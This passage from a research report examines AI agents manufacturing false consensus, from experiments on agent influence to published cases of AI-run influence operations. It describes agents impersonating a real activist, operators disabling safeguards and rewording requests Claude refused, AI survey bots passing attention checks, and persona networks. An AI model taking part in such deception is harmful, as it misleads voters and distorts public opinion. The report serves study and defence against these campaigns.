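A few agents strengthened agreement, a moderate number disrupted it, and a large majority restored it. The researchers explain these three results by who adapted to whom, which they measured by how far each side's wording moved towards the other side's starting point.

With three agents, the agents moved more (0.82) than the humans (0.58), though three agents are too few for the difference to be statistically significant. The agents adopted the humans' way of describing the figure and helped it spread. With eight or more agents, the humans moved significantly more than the agents. In the groups with eight and twelve agents, however, neither side fully adopted the other's description, and the group ended with competing descriptions. With eighteen agents, the six humans largely adopted the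 agents' language.

The groups with 3 and 18 agents reached about the same level of agreement but on very different descriptions, so measuring agreement alone would not have revealed the change. The group of 3 settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit", and the group of 18 on "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". The use of comparisons with real things fell from 0.80 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

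### How the agents' wording spread

The agents had an unplanned advantage because copies of one model describe a figure in similar ways. Their first sentences were much closer to one another than the humans' were. They also changed their wording less from round to round, while humans borrowed more from their partners, especially in the first 20 rounds. A person who met several agents in a row heard roughly the same description each time, whereas descriptions from other humans varied.

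The agents' shared training thus partly replaced an operator and affected the humans much as deliberate coordination would have.

Chen, Liu and colleagues also estimated how much of the final vocabulary came from agents. Their measure adjusts for the number of humans and agents, so an even contribution would be 50%. When agents made up a third of the group, their contribution was 60.7%, which means each agent contributed about one and a half times as much as each human. The researchers applied a similar measure to the ideas behind the words, such as whether a description treated the figure as an animal or as a set of shapes. When agents made up 75% of the group, all the ideas that survived to the end had spread through the agents.

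Three further groups, each with 16 humans and 8 agents, were used to test what gives agents influence. In one group, the agents were told to imitate their partners. Agreement did not change significantly, but the agents had less influence on the ideas. In another, the agents were told to stick to their own wording. Their influence on the ideas more than doubled relative to their influence on the words, while agreement fell by a further 9.6%.

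In the naming game, a stubborn quarter of the group could win over the rest, but in the description game, a stubborn third left the group more divided. The scoring may be one reason. The naming game penalizes a near miss as much as a complete mismatch, so people who hold out do badly. The description game gives partial credit when two sentences overlap, so people can keep some of their own wording and still earn something. Some political positions are all-or-nothing, such as whether a party official certifies a result, while others allow partial agreement, such as how to describe an opponent.

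The last of these groups used a smaller model from the same family, with 7 billion parameters instead of 32 billion. Agreement returned to 0.725, slightly above the all-human level. The smaller model could not keep its descriptions consistent from round to round, so it had no steady influence on the humans, who converged among themselves. An operator who chose a smaller model to save money might therefore produce many posts but have little influence on what the group settles on. Both models are much weaker than those available in late 2026, and nobody knows where the three regimes would begin and end with a stronger one.

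### Resistance to suspected AI partners

After the game, participants reviewed nine of their exchanges. For each, they guessed whether the partner had been a human or an AI and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description.

In groups where agents made up half or less of the members, people were less willing to adopt descriptions from partners they took for AI. Across all the groups, willingness was about 0.46 points lower for these partners, after adjusting for how close the description was to the participant's own and to the group's average. People were more willing to adopt descriptions closer to the group's average, which Chen, Liu and colleagues interpret as pressure to conform.

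With 75% agents, the penalty disappeared, and people were 0.88 points more willing to follow partners they took for AI. Yet they agreed less with the group's final description than people in the group with three agents did, so they had adopted a convention they did not much like. We would expect this if a norm can change while private attitudes stay the same, although the group was only describing a tangram.

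The reversal depends on at most 54 answers from six people. The evidence for the penalty has a different weakness. Participants guessed their partners' identity partly from the sentences themselves, and a stilted sentence may seem both artificial and unappealing, in which case people would avoid it even if they did not care who wrote it.

Studies that assign the partner's identity at random avoid this problem and have not found the same resistance. In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), a language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to convince a machine. The topics included whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. On immigration, Chen, Kalla and colleagues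 found no difference between a chatbot that said it was human and one that said it was an AI.

These results concern arguments, which a reader can judge without knowing who made them, whereas evidence about a norm depends on who is speaking. If a voter learns that forty apparent neighbours are software, their reasons for doubting an election result are as good or bad as before, but their doubts are no longer evidence of what her neighbours think. Revealing that the speakers are software should therefore weaken a synthetic consensus more than it weakens an argument. How much more is unknown, and the experiments on forged comments, in which most warnings failed, suggest that readers may not discount fake voices as fully as they should.

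### From the tangram game to a real community

The main comparison appears to have tested each share of agents on only one group, since the participant numbers fit exactly one session of 24 per share. The significance tests compare individuals, but group members influence one another, and different chance pairings early on might have changed the result. The drop in agreement when agents made up one third of the group is the best-supported result, because the two groups with 8 copying or stubborn agents also showed weak agreement. The stronger agreement with 3 agents and with 18 is less certain.

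Another difficulty is the number of agents required. In the group with 18 agents, each person had 23 possible partners, 18 of them agents, and so met an agent in 78% of rounds on average. An operator would need 3,000 agents to reproduce this ratio in a forum with 1,000 active people. The ratio would be easier to reach in a small community. If six members of a county party committee talk mainly in one online group, 18 convincing accounts would be enough, though the six would probably question who the newcomers were.

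Chen, Liu and colleagues show that agents can shift a group's convention through ordinary participation, without anyone giving them a message to spread. They present their findings as a measurement of the conditions under which malicious swarms could create an appearance of grassroots agreement, which goes further than the experiment does. The agents had no political aim, the players had no stake in how anyone described a tangram, and nobody was trying to learn what a wider public thought.

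### Three agents in a group chat

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, gave agents opposing opinions. Their experiment also had 127 participants, this time from Britain and the United States. Each participant joined a group chat with three GPT-4o agents and discussed one factual statement and one question of values, such as a policy preference. Participants rated their opinion from −50 to +50 and their confidence from 0 to 100, at the start and after each of four rounds of chat.

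The researchers varied how many agents disagreed with the participant. The results below are for the factual statements.

| Condition | What the agents did | Change in opinion | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | All three opposed the participant throughout | Fastest and largest | Rose early |
| Minority | One opposed the participant and two agreed | Slowest and smallest | Rose less than in the other conditions |
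| Diffusion | One opposed at first, another joined in round three and the last in round four | Smaller than with a majority | Rose late |

Opinions changed more in the majority condition than in the diffusion condition, by 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations depending on the round. These are large differences for a chat within a half-hour session. Midway through, people who faced a united majority were also more confident than people who faced a lone dissenter. By the end, people in the diffusion condition were also more confident than those in the minority condition, by 0.77 standard deviations. Lee and Lee suggest that when agents switch sides one after another, people experience it as growing evidence even if nobody has offered any.

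They attribute these effects to the pattern of agreement rather than to what the agents wrote. But three opponents can make more arguments than one, and in the contest with expert debaters, the number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was. Some of the majority's effect may therefore have come from extra arguments. A cleaner test would vary only the number of names attached to the arguments while keeping the arguments the same.

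On questions of values, changes were smaller and differed less consistently between conditions. In the Bern experiment, by contrast, a unanimous group of five people strongly influenced spoken answers to political questions. Participants in the chat did not have to answer aloud in front of other people, and they may have cared less about making a good impression on software.

In Lee and Lee's study, people treated agreement among agents as a reason to change their minds on factual questions, but gave it less weight on questions of values. Whether officials counted the votes correctly is a factual question and whether a losing candidate should concede is a question of values, so an operator might do better by spreading doubt about the count than by arguing that losers need not concede. But Lee and Lee asked participants only for their own opinions, not for what they thought other people believed.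 Agreement among agents could have a small effect on someone's values and a larger one on what they perceive the norm to be.

Some participants resisted the agents' influence. In written comments, people who found the agents repetitive or unresponsive often inferred that the group was coordinating to pressure them, and held their original view more firmly. In the minority condition, some dismissed the two supportive agents as "yes-men" and credited the lone opponent with independence. When agents in the diffusion condition changed sides without explanation, some participants suspected that someone was orchestrating the discussion.

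Agreement is thus most effective when it looks independent, and agents that push the same line too uniformly can weaken its effect. Lee and Lee warn that an operator could also exploit resistance by having agents attack a belief so crudely that its holders cling to it.

### The missing experiment

No study has yet measured a lasting change in a real political norm caused by covert agents. No published experiment appears to have tested a group of AI agents that posed as unrelated people while one operator directed them towards a political goal. The Zurich accounts were covert and under common control, but they hardly ever appeared together. In the tangram game, agents did interact as a group, though no operator directed them to promote a message.

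In *Testing Theories of Political Persuasion Using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) measured democratic reciprocity, which concerns how people treat their political opponents. Of the outcomes measured in these experiments, it is the closest to a democratic norm. All four kinds of AI message they tested changed attitudes on the issues, but the effects on reciprocity were weaker and inconsistent. People who moved towards the other side's position did not necessarily become more willing to respect that side. However, the messages argued about policy and were not designed to change what participants thought was normal.

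It is also unclear how long agents' effects on groups last. The longest follow-up, at five to ten months, tracked opinions after a conversation with one persuader. Both group experiments ended within a single session, so they cannot show whether anyone still used the agents' language or held their conclusions the next day.

Researchers could fill much of this gap by recruiting volunteers to several dozen small discussion forums and adding agents with a common aim to half of the forums. They could ask everyone before, afterwards and six months later what they think other members and the wider public accept. Comparing whole forums would avoid having only one group per condition. But participants would have to know that some members might be AI, as the tangram players did, and this could make them more suspicious than people in an ordinary forum. Not telling them would make the test more realistic,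 but users of r/ChangeMyView objected when researchers did this.

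## Effects that pass through feeds, chatbots and polls

In the experiments on AI agents, participants read what the agents wrote. An operator's accounts can also affect people who never see them, by supplying likes that ranking software counts, web pages that chatbots summarise and answers that pollsters add up. The resulting feed, summary or poll may look more trustworthy than an anonymous post. Harassment works differently, by removing real people from the discussion.

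### Ranking systems

Most social media feeds rank posts using software that predicts what each user will respond to, based partly on the likes, replies and shares each post has already received. Fake likes can therefore put a post in front of people who follow none of the accounts that liked it.

A simple model shows what an operator might gain. Suppose that each engagement with a post leads the software to show it to k more users, and that a share q of those users engage in turn. If kq is below 1, then F fake engagements produce

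extra views = Fk / (1 − kq)

With invented values of k = 20 and q = 3%, 100 fake likes lead to 5,000 extra views and 150 real engagements. If only 1% of viewers engage, the same 100 likes lead to 2,500 views and 25 real engagements. Fake engagement therefore brings more views and real engagements to a post that people already find interesting. Real ranking systems use many signals and may discount suspicious accounts, so outsiders can't put reliable numbers into this formula.

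Pescetelli, Barkoczi and Cebrian (2022) simulated a more indirect effect in *Bots influence opinion dynamics without direct human-bot interaction*. A single bot, making up 1% of the simulated population, could shift the average opinion even among people who had no direct contact with it, because its behaviour affected what the recommender system learned and then showed to others. As in the simulated spiral of silence, the result depends on the rules the researchers gave their artificial people.

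Fake engagement is easy to buy. In a test by NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, more than 30,000 inauthentic accounts delivered over 100,000 units of engagement across seven platforms. The test doesn't show how many extra people saw the posts. Evidence that fake engagement widens an audience comes mostly from marketing. Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026) cites a report in Vulture that marketers pay networks of accounts to create buzz around songs and films, and that this buzz can trigger algorithms and attract genuine attention.

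Political operators manipulate view counts too. In September 2026, at least eight posts on X carried AI-fabricated videos, under a CNN logo, in which American celebrities appeared to urge people not to vote for Democrats, according to The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that Russian operators were using bots to inflate the view counts of such posts, quoted in Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026).

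A high view count might make a reader think a video is already common knowledge, and it might persuade a journalist to cover it. It may also improve the video's ranking, depending on how much weight the platform gives to views. Inflated counts also mislead researchers who use views to measure reach. The reporting is good evidence that operators inflated view counts, but it doesn't establish that they gained a large human audience.

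### What chatbots repeat

Planted material can get into a chatbot's answers through web search or training data. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a page published in the morning can affect an answer that afternoon. Material in the text that developers collect for training takes longer to have an effect, but it can affect answers even when the chatbot doesn't search.

The clearest recent case probably involved search. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. Researchers linked it to Storm-1516, the Russian-aligned campaign behind the stories about Zelenskyy's luxury purchases. Jessica Brandt writes in *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) that more than 850,000 people viewed the video in a day,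 before X suspended the account that posted it. If that figure comes from X's view counter, it may include repeat views and bots.

NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, found that almost 24 hours after the video appeared, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim when asked whether Talarico had been accused of sexual abuse. It found the same claim in Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, which cited pages that didn't mention the matter.

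Brandt argues that the chatbots made the claim seem more authoritative by presenting it as an answer, and helped it reach a much broader audience than a meme could. The first point is plausible, but the second can't be assessed without knowing how many voters asked the chatbots about it. Someone who asks whether Talarico has faced such an accusation has probably already heard about it, so the chatbot is more likely to confirm a rumour than to start one. Brandt also notes that Storm-1516 may have benefited from the chatbots without deliberately targeting them.

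### Audits of the Pravda network

NewsGuard tested planted content more systematically by putting 15 false claims to ten chatbots. The claims were spread by 150 sites in the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that pose as news outlets. The chatbots repeated the network's arguments a third of the time, according to infoDOCKET's (2025) summary of the audit. The finding raised fears of "LLM grooming", in which an operator floods the web with falsehoods so that language models will absorb them.

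*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) found a much smaller effect. In April 2025, its researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, using four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and Gemini produced about two thirds of those. Thirty-four answers (8%), nearly all from Copilot, cited a Pravda site. Four of the 34 used the site to support a falsehood, and about a third of the others presented it as one side of "conflicting reports".

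The choice of questions explains much of the gap between 33% and 5%. Three of the 13 prompts concerned broad claims that major news outlets had debunked, and these produced none of the 34 citations. Fourteen citations came from NewsGuard's own, very specific prompts and 20 from prompts that closely matched obscure Pravda stories, such as ones about biological laboratories in Armenia. The paper also criticises NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for counting some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation.

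The researchers attribute the citations to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little. If the only pages about an alleged laboratory belong to the Pravda network, a chatbot that searches for it will find those pages. This explains the pattern in the audit better than grooming does, but it is only partly reassuring, because an operator can create a data void by inventing an event. Talarico had plenty of press coverage, but for the first few hours nobody had published a rebuttal of this accusation.

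Chatbots mostly did well in a later test. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six of them 30 questions based on 15 Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the claims about three quarters of the time. They left falsehoods unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. AI summaries in search engines did worse than both, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of the claims they appeared for. NewsGuard had already fact-checked all 15 falsehoods, so the test is weak evidence of how these tools would handle a new rumour on its first day.

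One of these falsehoods was about public opinion. When researchers asked ChatGPT how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, it answered that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. A less careful answer would have made the invented numbers look like the result of research.

Evidence for the slower route, through training data, is harder to find. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government in Chinese than in English, which the researchers linked to state control of the media. The pattern extended to other countries with little media freedom. A government that controls most of a country's press can apparently affect what models learn, but a few hundred websites contribute far less text. Training can also help correct falsehoods. Work by Morgan Wack and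 others suggests that models answer questions about them much better once fact-checking articles have entered their training data.

### Automated survey respondents

A good poll should correct a false impression left by a comment thread, because it asks people directly, but only if people are the ones answering. Many surveys now recruit paid participants online, and an operator, or someone who just wants the money, can have an AI agent fill in the questionnaire.

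If agents make up a share c of respondents, then

measured share = (1 − c) × true share + c × share among agents

After the 2020 election, 74% of Americans in one survey accepted the result. If 4% of the respondents had been agents that all rejected it, the figure would have been 71%, and the norm would have looked much the same. Agents can more easily change which side appears to be ahead in a close contest. If one candidate leads by 480 to 470 in a poll of 1,000 people, adding eleven agents that all support the other candidate would reverse the lead.

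In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI survey respondent that kept a consistent persona and remembered its earlier answers. It passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, the questions researchers include to catch people who aren't reading.

That result measures how vulnerable surveys are but doesn't show how many agents are answering them. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in a reply that the warnings overstate the case and conflate distinct risks. One co-author works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants, and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's article rejected the reply.

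The most direct evidence on prevalence, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated but Routinely Approved* (2026), supports part of each side's case. Low prevalence makes it unlikely that AI has already distorted online surveys in general, but concentrated submissions can still seriously distort a few. For example, if 1% of the submissions across twenty surveys of equal size were AI-assisted and all of them fell in one survey, they would make up a fifth of that survey's answers. Routine approval means that researchers are not catching these submissions. However, "AI-assisted" is a broad category that includes people who paste in a chatbot's answer to save time, with no political aim.

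Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes another analysis, which concluded that chatbots had not yet infiltrated the data. Two of that analysis's authors work for Prolific, but Natalia Pinzón, an outside specialist in survey integrity, called the work "rigorous". For now, dishonest humans may be the larger problem. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, a researcher named Litman describes a global trade in survey fraud, including Facebook posts in which people buy and sell worker IDs. He found that apparent bots were often people abroad with poor English who wanted the payment.

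Low estimates might also reflect undetected agents. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) compared how people and several language models answered three real surveys. Existing software for detecting AI-written text easily caught simple uses of AI, but did little better than chance against agents that took on a full human persona. Those agents still left traces in their behavior across a survey. Combining these cues raised the detection score by an average of 0.14 over the best existing detector, on a standard scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

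In the experiments in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), agents that operated a web browser often admitted to being AI and refused to answer surveys meant for people. An operator would presumably look for a model that answered without disclosing that it was AI.

### Invented polls

Faking a poll is easier than infiltrating one. In August 2026, a firm called Median Strategies published results for three American races without surveying anyone. It later called this a "short-term social experiment". A 21-year-old recent graduate was behind it, according to Axios.

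A fake poll showed Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass leading her challenger by about 12 points. Bass's campaign shared it as evidence that she was "gaining momentum", and the *California Post* covered it. *What to know about the fake election poll numbers* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026) traced the effect on prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome. On Kalshi, the price of a bet on Bass rose from about 63 to 65 cents within fifteen minutes. On Polymarket, about twenty accounts bought thousands of contracts in her favour six minutes after the post, in a market where the typical trade that week had been under $10. Someone probably traded on the false number, though the price hardly moved.

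The fake polls for Wisconsin and Nevada drew little reaction. In Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, Median gave Francesca Hong a 23-point lead over David Crowley, who won by half a point. Nobody has shown that the poll affected the vote. Observers already considered Hong the clear favourite, so her supporters could have been complacent without it.

The New York Times, RealClearPolitics and FiftyPlusOne left the polls out of their databases. FiftyPlusOne had asked the firm where it got its list of voters and which company had supplied part of the sample, and received no reply. Its head of research, Mary Radcliffe, admits that a better-prepared faker might have given plausible answers. An operator with a language model could easily write those answers, along with a full set of invented survey responses. A fake poll on whether people accept an election result would also be harder to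 expose than one on a race, since there would be no later vote to check it against.

### Harassment and withdrawal

An operator can drive away real opponents instead of adding fake supporters. On the forum where 300 people wanted to throw out a vote count and 700 didn't, abuse that silenced 400 of the opponents would leave 300 people on each side, none of them agents.

Operators can also get a platform to silence people for them. In December 2021, Meta announced that it had removed a network in Vietnam whose members submitted hundreds, and in some cases thousands, of complaints against critics of the government, hoping Facebook would remove those critics. The announcement documents the method, but not how many critics stopped posting.

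Withdrawal after online abuse is well documented among journalists. UNESCO's *The Chilling* (2021) drew on a survey of 901 journalists in 125 countries, in which 73% of the women had experienced online violence. About 30% of the women said they had responded by censoring themselves on social media, and 20% had withdrawn from all online interaction. Around 41% believed that attacks on them were linked to organised disinformation campaigns. The survey is good evidence that abuse silences people, but weaker evidence about who organised it, because the respondents had little means of checking.

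The idea that AI agents will drive large numbers of ordinary people out of politics is still a prediction. It rests partly on simulations of the spiral of silence and on experiments about people's willingness to speak, neither of which records anyone leaving a debate. Agents would clearly reduce the work needed to harass people. A troll farm has to choose its targets, whereas software could send personal abuse to every election official in a state.

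Exposure may also weaken harassment less than it weakens a false majority, because an official who receives forty threats has reason to worry if even one might come from a real person.

### Mistaking people for bots

Awareness of bots can also lead people to misjudge what bots are doing. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company. Social media users soon reported calmer replies and fewer trolls, and many concluded that the strikes had knocked out Russia's bots. President Zelenskyy said that it felt easier to breathe on social media.

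A chart that seemed to confirm this showed automated traffic from Yandex's network dropping almost to zero, but the "bots" it counted were mostly web crawlers, programs that index pages for search engines, as Facciani (2026) explains in *The Russian Bots Didn't Disappear. So Why Did the Internet Feel Nicer?* In *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*, the network analysis company Graphika examined claims that accounts supporting Germany's AfD, Britain's Reform UK and Donald Trump's MAGA movement had gone quiet. It found no notable decline, so some of the people who felt relieved had perhaps been mistaking fellow citizens for Russian bots.

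That mistake also distorts perceived norms. On the forum where 400 agents raised visible support for throwing out the count from 30% to 50%, a reader who dismisses all the supporters as bots would conclude that real support is zero. That is further from the true figure of 30% than the inflated 50% is. She may then be unprepared when real neighbours refuse to accept the result.

Alarm about disinformation can also lower trust in the media, make people more sceptical of credible information and increase support for repressive policies, according to research cited in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* The paper adds that Russian campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets.

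## AI-run influence operations found so far

Most public evidence about how operators use AI comes from the companies that make the models. OpenAI and Anthropic look for accounts that break their rules, ban them, and search the internet for the text those accounts generated. In most of the cases they published in 2025 and 2026, people chose the message, and AI helped with writing, translation or managing fake accounts. Journalists have reported a few campaigns in which agents did nearly all the work, but there is less evidence for those.

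### Writing, translating and planning

The simplest use is to have a chatbot write the posts. One person in Kenya repeatedly asked Claude, Anthropic's model, for exactly 50 tweets that would pass for spontaneous comments by ordinary citizens. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes nine influence operations, many of the tweets praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The same person used the same template to promote retail brands. A human had chosen the topic, talking points and hashtags beforehand, so this is AI-assisted content production, the lowest of the three levels of use.

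OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes several such operations. In "Trolling Stone", ChatGPT users in Pakistan, Armenia, Uruguay and probably elsewhere wrote comments about a Russian arrested in Argentina as an alleged cult leader. Most of the comments appeared under articles that the operation had also generated, and staff were told to post 20 times a day from each fake account. In "No Bell", one user, probably in Russia, wrote articles for African news sites, many under the byline of a Dr Manuel Godsin, who does not appear to exist. In both operations, someone tried to remove the long dashes that readers associate with AI writing. "Fish Food" supplied posts to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, and to other accounts with no declared link to Rybar.

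An influence operation may also use AI only to advertise a larger deception. Operators in Russia used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, a self-described community of experts in Israel with a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. The articles on the institute's website did not come from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of the 36 articles it checked were copied from work published elsewhere, including one on migration that the site credited to an Australian professor of food science. Fortune (2026) contacted a listed author who had not known the site was using her name. The institute rejected the accusation that it was not a legitimate think tank. A few real people in Israel may have represented it, but OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators.

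OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese campaigns, "Data Center Bandwagon" and "Tech and Tariffs", that used ChatGPT to produce short comments and cartoons. The operators of Data Center Bandwagon probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. They asked for code to automate logins on several platforms, and their internal reports discussed backup accounts and believable daily-life personas. The campaign was therefore moving towards centrally managed synthetic personas, though it used ChatGPT mostly to write comments. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian operation that used invented journalists and a think tank to spread geopolitical messages.

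Some operators use AI to do the work of planners and administrators. According to Anthropic, three Iranian state-aligned institutions used Claude to write manuals, persona systems, target databases and a nine-part plan for influence abroad. One of them ran a "content factory" in which dozens of activists repackaged material from the security services, and it paid for promotion on more than 100 Iranian channels. People still did much of the posting in these operations.

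An influence operation can be heavily automated without being a swarm. In Bangladesh, one person rotated through 29 Claude accounts with a program called "fake_news_3.py". On each run, it requested 15 headlines, 3 invented stories and 15 image prompts. It produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, which other software turned into videos and scheduled on YouTube. The stories favoured the Awami League, a party out of power since 2024, though Anthropic found no proof that the party was involved. The program needed very little supervision, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it adapted its output to viewers' responses or divided work among agents.

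### Networks of invented people

A French advertising agency, LKM Company, ran about 70 websites that posed as independent local newsrooms. Each had invented journalists and a matching X account, and more than 250 other X accounts shared and commented on the articles. Anthropic counted at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The agency used software to send Claude real news stories with instructions to rewrite each one for a particular audience, and Claude returned text formatted for publication. Sometimes the agency had Claude slant the same story in opposite directions for different countries.

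One agency ran a network of centrally managed synthetic personas. Anthropic believes the agency took whichever side its customers paid for, but could not identify those customers. Anthropic also describes a heavy focus on the Democratic Republic of Congo, usually in support of its government, although the 318 articles on that subject were under 4% of the total. The network's Congolese news page was at one time its most shared account.

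If the network had divided 250 commenting accounts evenly among 70 sites, each site would have had fewer than four, too few to create a false majority in a busy discussion. But some of the accounts worked in clusters on Congolese topics, where their share of the comments could have been much higher.

BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, used Claude to build software that managed about 1,000 fake X accounts aimed at Malaysia. The software made new accounts behave normally for a while before using them, and regularly changed their internet addresses. It combined census data with millions of voter records to find divisions over race, religion and royalty in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Customers could choose how many artificial views each target received, and one request was for a million views on the prime minister's account.

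AI was used mainly for engineering in this case. Claude helped build the control panel, but a human operator set the targets, so this operation also belongs with managed personas. When Claude refused some requests, including one involving a defamatory dossier, the operator reworded them and kept building. The company also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

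A third network had about 300 accounts and attacked the Muslim Brotherhood. Anthropic linked its sole operator, with high confidence, to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The operator gave Claude a persona called "Deadshot" and a file that repeated the same mission in hundreds of sessions. Claude also helped write testimony that two people were to give at the UN Human Rights Council and that did not mention the Emirates. Anthropic refers to testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session" in its summary of trends, but says in its account of the case that it cannot confirm whether the testimony reached its intended audience.

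### One AI agent shared by a staff

The operation closest to an agent-run campaign in Anthropic's report worked for an exiled Iranian opposition movement. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran and its political front, and found that at least four of the people involved worked for the front's media outlets. They used a shared agent named "Viktor", which ran on Claude.

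Each workspace on the system had lasting memory files, which staff filled with banned words, approved sources, rules for managing accounts and ways to avoid detection. One worker added the movement's founding doctrine for others to reuse. The agent could then keep producing content without a person directing each session, and different workers' output followed the same rules even if the workers never spoke to one another. This coordination came from instructions that people had stored in advance, whereas simulated campaigners had coordinated by discussing results in a private channel.

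In one part of the operation, the agent impersonated a real activist. It read roughly 8,400 of the activist's Telegram posts to learn his style, and the operator told it in Persian that it was now that person. It then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know AI was involved. The impersonating accounts sent an invented news headline to more than 30 people at once. The operation also analysed 51,944 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran.

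A message that impersonates an activist the recipient knows may affect what the recipient thinks is acceptable more than several messages from anonymous strangers, because the spiral of silence seems strongest among people who know one another. Nobody has measured that effect in this case.

The operation falls between managed personas and an autonomous swarm. It had memory and some independence, and software adjusted Instagram posts to different audiences, but a committee approved material and managers reviewed it. It is unclear whether agents in different workspaces ever divided up tasks among themselves, as they would in a swarm. Anthropic's description suggests that several workers shared an agent.

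### Agents that run the accounts themselves

The best evidence of more autonomous campaigns comes from a newspaper investigation, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), which reported that operators had deployed hundreds of AI agents built on Chinese models that anyone can download and modify. According to US officials and security researchers, the agents opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with false political posts and coordinated their messages. In most cases, the operators had switched off the safeguards that normally stop a model from doing this.

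The officials attributed one campaign to the Iranian state, one to the Chinese state and two to private Israeli companies. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a reprint of the investigation, describes the Iranian campaign in the most detail. The campaign's accounts posed as ordinary residents of large American cities, tagged journalists and politicians, and spread memes and criticism of the Republican Party. They were active in the first half of 2026 and had nearly 80,000 followers. That figure may include fake followers and, if it is a total across accounts, may count some people more than once.

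IntelEye, one of the Israeli companies, disputes the officials' description. A US official said that IntelEye's agents had created thousands of accounts and discussed the coming Israeli election. In The Jerusalem Post's account of the *NYT* report, the company's co-founder Maor Sellek says it bought 10,000 accounts and gave agents control of them, but only about 1,000 worked. He called the project defensive research and said the agents' comments did little to boost engagement. The company has good reason to play down what it did. Still, if it bought the accounts, its agents did not handle every stage of the campaign.

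In October 2026, Schroeder and colleagues judged that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms operating at scale. The reports above are hard to reconcile with a strong reading of that judgement. Schroeder and colleagues also wrote that the use of small, freely downloadable models in coordinated real-world campaigns "remains untested". The newspaper's sources describe something close to such use, although they do not give the models' size.

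The judgement still holds on a narrower reading, however. The campaigns had many agents and some coordination, but the accounts do not establish whether the agents kept stable identities, learned from responses or reassigned tasks as a group. Officials, speaking anonymously, called the campaigns crude and released no data that outsiders could check. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), as quoted in the reprint, supports part of their story by describing AI systems that "produce, adapt, and distribute content with minimal human intervention". The campaigns are therefore not proof of a mature swarm, though they probably count as early or partial examples of the top level.

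### How far the operations reached

The companies rate most operations on the Breakout Scale. The ratings do not follow the number of accounts or the sophistication of the AI.

| Operation | Reach found | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan tweets | None outside the network | One |
| "Tech and Tariffs" | Little or no engagement | One |
| "Data Center Bandwagon" | No meaningful spread | None given |
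| LKM's news sites | Little engagement from real people | Two |
| Malaysian platform | Millions of likes or views on its own dashboard, unverified | Two |
| Iranian opposition network | Its own broadcasters and accounts; real engagement unknown | Two |
| Bangladeshi videos | Several platforms; no wider audience found | Three |
| Emirati network | Several platforms; wider attention unconfirmed | Three |
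| Iranian state institutions | Channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards | Three |
| Burke Institute | Few views per post; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | Low Three |
| "Fish Food" | From 57 to over 150,000 views for posts from one batch | High Three |
| "Trolling Stone" | Single-digit engagement; some articles on Argentine news sites | Low Four |
| "No Bell" | Few followers on Facebook; articles on African news sites | Low Four |
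| Central African radio | Daily FM broadcasts and local news outlets | Four |

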